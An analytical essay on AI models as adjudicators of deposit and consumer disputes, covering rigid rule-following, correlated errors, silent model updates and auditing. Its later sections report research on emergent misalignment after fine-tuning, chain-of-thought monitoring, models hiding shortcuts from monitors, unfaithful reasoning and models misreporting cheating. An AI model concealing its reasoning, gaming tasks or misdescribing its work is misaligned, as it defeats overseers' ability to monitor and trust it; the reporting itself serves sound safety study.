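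The argument from students is weaker than it sounds. Learner drivers probably keep to the speed limit more closely than experienced drivers, but this doesn't mean that speeding is a skill. Judges are better than students at many things but may be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. Showing that the judges' departures were wise would require evidence that they led to better outcomes, which the experiment did not measure.

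Not every judge accepts the description either. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, says that if binding law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she says a judge can also warn the lawyers early that they may not like the ruling and suggest a settlement, rule from the bench instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. Bankruptcy judges also have a limited power to "do equity", meaning they can soften a rule where it works unfairly. A model that only returned the correct result would do none of this.

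Katz and Zamir's main finding is more troubling for AI judges than formalism alone. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, while the people in the experiments balanced the two. Asking the models to give reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they were still far more rigid than people.

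Suppose a lease says that a tenant who fails to report a leak within 24 hours must pay for the damage. One tenant missed the deadline because she was in hospital, and another because he was at a festival. Many people would excuse the first and charge the second. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would charge both under one instruction and give the deadline no weight under the other. One sentence in the prompt would then decide all such cases, and neither version would distinguish between the two tenants as many people would.

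Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a similar gap in contract disputes. When the other party faced real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Posner's explanation is that models learn from the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions that justify their rulings by rules and precedents, whatever else influenced them, and a model trained on those opinions learns the justifications but not the other influences. The explanation is plausible, though neither experiment tested it. It would also explain why the models were so exact in the car-accident case, since rules and precedents supply an answer in that case.

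*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts that AI adjudication will encourage courts to value "codified justice", which machines are good at, over "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment. AI adjudication will also benefit from this shift. If the shift happens, people may no longer mind losing equity, because they will judge courts by their consistency.

An operator could use the models' rigidity by running each case twice, once with an instruction to follow the law and once with an instruction to decide justly. If the verdicts differed, the case would go to a person, who would do the balancing that the models did not. This would work only as well as the model judges what is just, and landlords would fairly object if it flagged every case with a sympathetic tenant.

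### The same mistake in every court

The squared-error example doesn't account for whether other judges would repeat a mistake, which matters when a court asks for a second opinion. If two human judges err independently, the average of their sentences has a squared error of 16 ÷ 2, or 8, which is below the model's 10. Averaging two independent runs of the model gives 9 + ½, or 9.5. Averaging more runs cannot bring the error below 9, because every run includes the same three extra months.

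Human judges are not fully independent of one another. They attend similar law schools and follow the same precedents, and sometimes a whole bench shares a prejudice. An operator who discovers a shared error in a model can correct it for every later case at once, but until then, a person who suffers from the error has no other decision-maker to turn to.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms using language models to screen job applicants in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of the same pool for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of people would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model with the same ranking, the figure would be 75 per cent. When each firm picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent still got no interview. Any competent recruiter would presumably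 have rejected some of these applicants. But the models' errors also overlapped, so others were probably rejected by all 20 firms because the models misjudged them in the same way.

### Nine models, about two votes

The natural remedy is a panel of models from different companies, which would also mean a court didn't have to adopt one company's theory of contract. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this, since it shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows if each member is right more often than not and the members err independently.

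Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models err independently. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

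k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models one added, the total could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more alike. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies. On Kohli's three sets of questions, panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Those annotators were not judges, and on contested sentences the majority answer may reflect a shared preference more than a correct answer.

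Results on other tasks are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A court that picked only the most accurate models for its panel would therefore get less diversity than it expected.

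The results on Colombian law are the closest to a judge's work. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions. The best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The average model got only about 75 per cent, so voting did much better than a model picked at random, and Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not help. Voting would help a court that doesn't know which model is best for its own cases, but may not help one that does.

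*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers more support for mixed panels. On reasoning problems, errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between different models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Panels with less correlated errors gained more from voting, but the gain almost disappeared on the hardest tests, where the models were about equally strong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the number of models in a jury matters less than how much their errors depend on one another.

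A panel of models may be more useful for finding hard cases than for deciding them. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9 per cent of the time when the models were unanimous and 63.1 per cent when they were not. A court could send the split cases to a person, which is what Posner wants for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so a court with similar results would send most of its caseload to people and still miss the cases that the models unanimously got wrong.

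### Appealing to the same model

Correlated errors weaken appeals as well as panels. Suppose the first judge and the appeal judge each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, and their errors have correlation ρ. If the first verdict was wrong, the chance that the appeal judge also gets the case wrong is 0.1 + 0.9ρ. The table applies this formula to the correlations from *LLMs as a Jury* and to the correlation that Kohli's figures imply for human annotators.

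| Who decides again | Correlation of errors | Chance that the appeal fails to correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.08 to 0.16 | 17 to 24% |
| A model from a different family | 0.47 | 52% |
| Another model from the same family | 0.52 | 57% |
| The same model, run again | 0.68 | 71% |

These correlations come from reasoning problems and sentence comparisons, so the percentages are illustrative and don't predict results in a court. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports higher correlations for small models estimating unknown quantities, with 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. If the server's output is repeatable and the appeal uses the same text, the correlation is 1 and the appeal cannot change the decision.

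A real appeal usually contains something new, such as an argument the first judge missed, and Suttle and Lillis showed that new arguments can change a model's verdict. But an appellant has to know which argument to make, and someone who lost because of a bias that doesn't appear in the model's stated reasons can't address it. An appeal to a person avoids most of this problem, provided the person reaches a view before reading the model's verdict. A reviewer who starts from the model's reasoning is likely to repeat some of its errors, which would make the correlation higher than the first row of the table suggests.

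## Whether a model stays the same over time

An appeal tests whether a second decision-maker would reach the same verdict on the same papers. We can also ask whether a deposit scheme's model would decide the carpet dispute the same way in December as in June. The model's weights can stay the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. But most operators rent a model through an API, a connection that sends each prompt to a company's servers and returns the answer, so that company controls most of the decision system.

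### What can change behind a name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list the changes a company can make without renaming its model. The company can replace the weights, store them with fewer digits to save memory, or route some requests to a different model. It can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters and document search used with the model.

Some model names are aliases, which the company can point at a newer model whenever it likes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while ten successive releases ran under it. All nine developers in the study also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently meant. Hosting companies add further differences. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's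 own API does not have.

A model's hidden instructions can change suddenly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Even if the company changes nothing, the law and the sources a model consults will change. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model set-ups on cases governed by either the old or the new version of an amended statute. All nine scored above 70 per cent on the new-law cases and below 25 per cent on the old-law cases. The more recent GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old law. If Parliament changed the deposit rules in May, a model might wrongly apply the new rules to a tenancy that ended in April. Putting the applicable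 text in the prompt should help, but the operator would have to update the prompt with every amendment.

### Ninety-nine disputes and two versions of Claude

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a dispute resolution platform where randomly selected panels of online jurors decide them. The complaints concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe a 2026 experiment in which language models received 99 of these cases and the same decision rules as the jurors.

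ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' own results. The researchers then gave the same cases to the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of them. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, 10 switched from the customer to the company, Lemon, and 1 switched the other way, so Lemon's share of wins rose from 86 to 95 per cent.

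The two versions of Claude agreed in 89 per cent of cases, mostly ones that Lemon won both times. Ten of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 lost under Opus 4.8. Overall, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 reduced customers' wins by nine, almost as much as switching to ChatGPT, which would have reduced them by eleven.

The article does not report how often either version gave different verdicts on repeated runs, so some of the 11 changes may be ordinary variation. But ordinary variation should be about equally likely to move a verdict in either direction. If it were exactly equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1.2 per cent of the time.

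The models' reasoning suggests that their rulings differed because they applied the burden of proof differently. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 to an online payment processor, made with a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had produced no authentication records linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 saw a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still bore the burden of proof. It added that a charge from a legitimate processor was more consistent with a data breach elsewhere than with a proven failure by Lemon.

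Both positions are arguable. A claimant normally has to prove a claim, but Lemon would presumably hold any authentication records, and a customer can hardly prove that they did not make a payment. If the decision rules said who had to prove what, one of the two model versions was misapplying them. If they didn't, Anthropic settled the question against most of these customers by releasing a new model, very likely without having thought about Lemon.

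All three authors have a stake in this subject. Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George is its director of research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. The article recommends panels of models, similar to the panels of people that Kleros already offers. Such panels don't remove errors that the models share. However, the authors have published the data, and the counts don't depend on their recommendation.

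The paper's main warning is that whoever chooses the decision-maker influences the result, since a company can use its terms and conditions to name the model version that favours it. It therefore suggests lists of approved models, disclosure of the exact version, and a right to challenge the choice.

### Upgrades in other kinds of judging

Newer models do not always favour companies, nor do they always become stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders. Each version change made the grading significantly harsher or more lenient, but the direction varied, even within one family of models. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

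*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how much a model's top-ranked 30 per cent of items changed from one version to the next. After subtracting ordinary variation between runs, the change was 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. Much of Mistral's unadjusted change was noise, because the old version's rankings varied so much between runs.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested 20 models on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each model wrote a critique and then gave a verdict. Differences in the critiques accounted for 51 points of the gap between versions of Google's Gemini and 35 points of the gap between versions of Opus. Differences in how the Opus versions turned critiques into verdicts accounted for another 30 points. In a deposit scheme, a new model might likewise find more fault with a tenant's evidence and require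 more evidence before ruling for the tenant. The paper recommends that operators report the exact model version and check any score threshold against current human decisions each time the version changes.

### Changes that nobody announces

An operator can test a new version before adopting it, but only if the company announces it. Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that companies had not disclosed. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate even when a model hasn't changed, so they looked for large, sudden shifts.

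The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes, a little under one per model per year. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details when asked about some of them, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or new instructions, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would have received a different verdict.

None of the 37 changes involved OpenAI's 19 models. At the average rate, about six would have, so a company can evidently keep a hosted model stable. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with *open weights*, which anyone can download. The host decides what to run, so these models can change even though the original file is public and users might expect them to be the most stable.

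*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the near-ties that make output at temperature zero unreliable. It searches for very short prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely output, so the reply varies from run to run. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two replies disappears. Of 53 hosted models monitored for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. It had announced this in its public changelog, but an operator who did not read the log would not have known that a different model was making the decisions.

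A model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined how OpenAI's models respond to users who express delusional ideas. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. This comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the reversal. The change was probably an improvement for users, but it would still be a problem for anyone who had certified the August model.

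### How long a pinned version lasts

A *pinned version* is an exact release that the provider promises not to replace. It protects an operator from model changes only while the provider still offers it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only about two weeks for previews.

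| Model | Date of version | Notice given | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

These versions last between 12 and 29 months. GPT-4o's notice period is three months, half the stated minimum for generally available models. Both Claude versions in the Kleros experiment are still available, and Anthropic says it will not retire Opus 4.7 before 16 April 2027 or Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027.

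Many legal relationships last longer than that. If a two-year lease signed in December 2024 had named Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its adjudicator, Anthropic would have retired the model more than a year before the lease ended. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but the landlord and tenants never agreed to let it judge their disputes. Hall's committed-model scheme has the same weakness.

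An operator who has customised a model faces the same deadlines, because OpenAI shuts down customised versions along with the model they are based on. Settings can also disappear. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default even through earlier API versions. A scheme that ran its old adjudicator at temperature zero can't use that setting after switching to one of these models.

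### Withdrawal by government order

Notice periods also depend on the provider being free to keep the model running. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic withdrew both. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but Newsday (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only for a select group of government-approved American organisations.

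The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the arrangement that has since emerged a de facto licensing system. OpenAI's notice periods already have an exception for safety or compliance concerns.

A foreign court that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its judge for nineteen days. It could have postponed its cases or used another model, which might have applied the burden of proof differently. The government may have had good reasons for the order, but neither the court nor the parties would have had any say in it.

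### Keeping a copy

An operator can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The operator then controls the weights, instructions, filters and numerical precision, and no provider can retire the model. Running an open model on someone else's server gives less protection, as the 34 changes to hosted open models show. One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a cryptographic fingerprint, so a customer can tell whether a model has changed.

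The operator has to maintain suitable hardware, since a new type of processor may reverse some close verdicts. The operator also gives up the strongest models, because the best open ones are some months behind. A scheme that handles £300 carpet disputes may not need the strongest model, and may prefer a slightly weaker one that will still be available when the lease ends.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again. That would help researchers, and perhaps an appeal court that wanted to know how a retired model would have ruled. Until then, nobody outside the company can test how a retired model would decide a case.

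### When a lesson spreads

An operator with its own copy of a model might want to change it, for example by training it further on the scheme's past awards. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, can also alter behaviour unrelated to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

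The effect of training therefore depends on the purpose the examples suggest as well as their content. A model trained on past awards in which landlords usually won might learn how to assess carpets, or it might learn to side with whoever owns the property. No experiment here tested this, but a scheme could check by giving the model other disputes, such as those about parking, before and after training.

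Ordinary tests may miss this kind of change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked the models about other subjects, such as whether they would accept being shut down or would take resources they didn't need. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, it behaved as if it had been trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and a change appeared only at 90 per cent.

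When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Measurements of its internal activity had shown the change even while reasoning was on. If an operator tested its adjudicator with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off to save money, the adjudicator could behave differently than it did in testing.

Kaplan used deliberately harmful data, and correct advice had a far smaller effect. He also cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without it. These experiments are a reason to retest an adjudicator after fine-tuning, but they don't suggest that it will become corrupt. The test needs more than one overall score, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with almost the same total rate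 of bad behaviour could differ substantially in which behaviours had changed.

### The argument for a judge that lasts a million years

Some writers think future AI could be far more stable than any human institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

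They begin by arguing that a stored mind could answer questions that the people who wrote a constitution never considered. Copies also protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of corruption, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the rate is about once in a hundred million. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from fires and earthquakes.

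An AI that runs an institution has to learn about the world, and learning may change its values, so storing the original system exactly is not enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose restarting the original system whenever a hard question arises and giving it only the facts it needs. Several copies could receive different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and then compare their conclusions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, compares the proposal to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

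The argument assumes that people will have learned how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody can do yet. The claim about millions of years also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values, since competition between them might then act like natural selection. An ordinary court is even less secure, because a legislature can abolish it or cut its budget.

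Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They are more confident about storing values than about keeping AI systems loyal to them, and they accept that they can't rule out every source of drift.

The Kleros experiment doesn't count against them, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are different models and nobody was trying to preserve Opus 4.7's approach to the burden of proof. Anyone can still put a new dispute to Opus 4.7, which is a limited form of consulting the original judge. Model files don't decay, and companies retire models to free capacity for new ones.

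Findings that presentation affects judgments are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use today's models in this way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat it as a sign of drift if a system's judgment depends on the order in which it heard the arguments. Suttle and Lillis found that order affected judgments even in models that started each case afresh and so could not have drifted between cases. Comparing several copies would expose this weakness, but exact copying would preserve any bias they all share.

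Kaplan's altered model passed tests of its behaviour, which is a problem for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman because they would rely on such tests to check that a system remained loyal. But measurements inside the model revealed the change, and all three hope that better tools of that kind will become available. This is only mild encouragement, because Kaplan studied just two small models.

A restarted judge would also depend on whoever described the world to it. Suppose that in 2090 carpets repair themselves overnight, and a landlord claims compensation for one that has stopped. A judge from 2026 would need somebody to explain what such a carpet is. The fault would sound like wear and tear if the explanation called it "exhaustion of the fibres", but might sound like damage if it called it "failure following heavy use". Using several summaries would reduce this dependence but not remove it,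 because somebody would have to write those too.

### How much sameness to want

A judge that stays the same helps people plan. The family with the carpet could rely on an answer given in their first month only if the same judge, or one bound by that answer, decided the case two years later. A fixed system is also harder to tamper with. A minister who wants a friend to win a tender can't have a line added to instructions that nobody can change. But if someone tampered with the system before it became unchangeable, the tampering will stay too.

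Keeping a model unchanged also preserves its mistakes. Suppose a scheme's current model decides 60 of every 1,000 disputes wrongly, and a new one decides only 40 wrongly, correcting 40 of the old errors but making 20 new ones. If the scheme upgrades, 20 people in every 1,000 disputes lose cases they would rightly have won before. There is still a strong reason to upgrade, because otherwise the scheme will decide 20 more disputes in every 1,000 wrongly for as long as it uses the old model.

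But a scheme often can't tell which model makes fewer mistakes, because there are no agreed correct answers on fair wear and tear to check them against. An upgrade may only replace one defensible view with another, as in the dispute over the card payment. The case for keeping the old model is then much stronger, because switching would upset people's expectations without clearly improving accuracy.

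A fixed judge also gives repeat players more time to learn its weaknesses. A letting agent could test a thousand versions of a letter on an exact copy of the model and send the one that won most often. These tactics might stop working when the model was updated, but they would work for years if it never changed. Most tenants have only one dispute, so they would never recover the cost of doing this.

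Rules can also become outdated. A scale of useful lives for carpets doesn't help with a self-repairing carpet, and a legislature may decide that landlords should bear more of the cost of wear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For a deposit scheme, this would mean that the responsible body could change the written rules, but the model's reading of them could not change just because a software company had released a new product.

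The scheme would still have to replace its model eventually. Before switching, it could run both versions several times on the same past disputes and publish which side gained from the change. It could also announce the switch date in advance and finish existing cases under the old version. If Lemon were using Opus 4.7 and considering Opus 4.8, the test would show the ten-to-one shift before any customer lost money to it. Lemon and its customers could then debate who should have to prove that a payment was authorised, and write the answer into the rules.

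## Whether a model's decisions can be audited

When a deposit scheme runs old disputes through two versions of its model, it is auditing itself. A family that has lost £300 needs evidence that doesn't depend on the scheme's word, and may want to know four different things:

1. Which system decided the case?
2. Would the same papers produce the same verdict again?
3. What in the papers caused the verdict?
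4. Do similar cases get similar verdicts?

An auditor may be able to answer some of these and not others.

### Proving which model ran

Before any dispute arises, the scheme can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, instructions and settings. This commits the scheme to that configuration, and an auditor has several ways to check that it was the one used.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor has to trust |
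|---|---|---|
| Replaying the decision | The weights, the full record and matching hardware | Nobody, except in near-ties |
| Signed statement from a secure processor | The chip's signature | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the fingerprint | The mathematics and the software that checks it |
| Test prompts | Ordinary customer access | That the operator handles test prompts like real cases |

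To replay a decision, the auditor loads the same weights, submits the recorded prompt and compares the results. The two texts should match exactly if the arithmetic is repeatable. If it isn't, the auditor can still check how probable each recorded word was in the replay. Suppose the scheme runs at temperature zero and its record says "landlord", but the replay gives "landlord" a probability of 49.7 per cent and "tenant" 50.3. Rounding could explain that difference, so a dishonest operator could change the outcome of the closest cases without leaving proof. But if the replay gives "landlord" only 2 per cent, somebody has altered the record or run something else.

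Companies that sell access to a model rarely hand over its weights. Some processors can record which software and weights they have loaded and sign the record with a key built into the chip, which lets an auditor check what was loaded without seeing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof offers a mathematical alternative, a short certificate that the fingerprinted weights produce a given output from a given input. *zkLLM* (2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion weights. That is slow, but renting a processor for a quarter of an hour costs little next to a £300 award. The method is harder to apply to the strongest commercial models, which are much larger.

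Without the operator's cooperation, an outsider can only send test prompts, as Chauvin and colleagues did every hour. Those prompts show which model answers the auditor today, but the family wants to know which model decided their case in March.

None of these methods shows where the weights came from. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only available audit is to check that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. Hatta would apply this check to training as well, which is difficult because the finished weights depend on the code, the data, the random numbers used in training and the hardware. A developer could disclose all 17 components on one industry checklist for a fully open release without enabling anyone to rebuild identical weights. Researchers have exactly rebuilt a handful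 of deep-learning models, but retraining a large language model is expensive. Until somebody exactly rebuilds the scheme's model, the family can have proof that the scheme ran a certain file without knowing whether a landlords' association supplied some of the training data.

### Running the decision again

To reproduce a verdict, an auditor needs the complete prompt, any documents the software retrieved, the settings, the random seed and the type of processor. This is only a few pages of text and some numbers, so the people running a scheme have no good reason not to keep it.

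The model itself is harder to keep. In England, people generally have six years to sue over a contract, while the pinned versions described earlier last between 12 and 29 months. A scheme that rents its model instead of running its own copy often won't be able to reproduce a verdict by the time a court asks about it.

A court can't rerun a human judge on the same case, so being able to rerun a model is a real advantage. But getting the same verdict each time doesn't show that the verdict is sound, because a book of verdicts decided by coin toss would be just as consistent.

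### Changing one fact and running it again

An auditor who can rerun a case can also change a detail and compare the results. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) bases the best argument for algorithmic decisions on this kind of testing. Human decisions are so ambiguous that the legal system often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated. An employer who turns down an applicant can always name some weakness in the application, and nobody can find out what he would have done with the same application from someone else. With an algorithm, an investigator can submit that application and see whether the decision changes. Somebody also had to specify what the algorithm should predict, which inputs it may use and which data to train it on, and a court can demand all of these. The argument holds only if the law requires people to keep the records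 and allow the tests.

Researchers can run a similar test on people by giving different judges different versions of a case. But they can't give one judge both versions without the judge noticing, and few judges volunteer.

Kleinberg and colleagues were writing mainly about algorithms that turn a list of inputs into a score, as the carpet formula does. An auditor can change the useful life, recalculate the award and know that nothing else has changed. If each of the formula's three inputs had 20 possible values, the auditor could try all 8,000 combinations and would then know how the formula behaves in every case.

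A language model's input is the whole text rather than a list of features, so an auditor can test only the features somebody thought to suspect. Some of these are hard to change without altering the rest of the text. Replacing "Clarke" with "Khan" is easy, but removing the two children means rewriting every sentence that mentions toys or school runs, and rewording alone can change a verdict.

Even the easy test needs a control. Suppose the tenant wins as Clarke and loses as Khan, on a system with repeatable output. The name changed the outcome, but the case may have been so close that almost any edit would have changed it. The auditor should therefore also try twenty other English surnames and twenty Pakistani ones. If the tenant wins with all the English names and loses with most of the Pakistani ones, the model is treating the Khans worse because of what their name suggests. If the tenant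 also loses with nine of the English names, the decision is unstable and the family was unlucky.

So an auditor can also rerun an altered case through a language model, which is valuable, but can't be sure of having tested everything relevant. The auditor also lacks a clear statement of what the model is for, because its developer trained it on a vast range of text and tasks, none of which is "apply the deposit rules".

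### Why the stated reasons may not be the causes

Reading the model's reasons would be much quicker, but they may not explain its decision. A model can settle on a verdict in its internal calculations and then produce the reasons that usually accompany such a verdict. Training mostly rewards reasons for being persuasive or for leading to a right answer, and seldom for accurately describing what happened inside the model.

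The reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer is better evidence, since every word of it becomes input for what follows. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually reward this reasoning only indirectly, by grading the final answer, so it may contain things that are missing from the answer, such as an intention to cheat. An OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and results.

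But a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In cases where the hint changed the answer, and so was known to be a cause, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring, the reasoning never mentioned the race or gender that had reversed a decision.

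Those models are old, and newer figures come from Google. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety work on that model, and Google also published a longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about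 as often as before.

A deposit scheme could easily make the same mistake by penalising its model whenever the reasoning mentioned a tenant's surname. The model might then stop mentioning surnames but still use them to decide cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any working.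 The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems this way. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The 40-minute figure comes from mathematics and may not hold for law, but a person could probably think through a dispute over a carpet patch in less time than that. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing anything down does not need to write down its real grounds for a decision. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

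Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. When UK AISI asked models about tasks they had cheated on, even those that acknowledged what they had done often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

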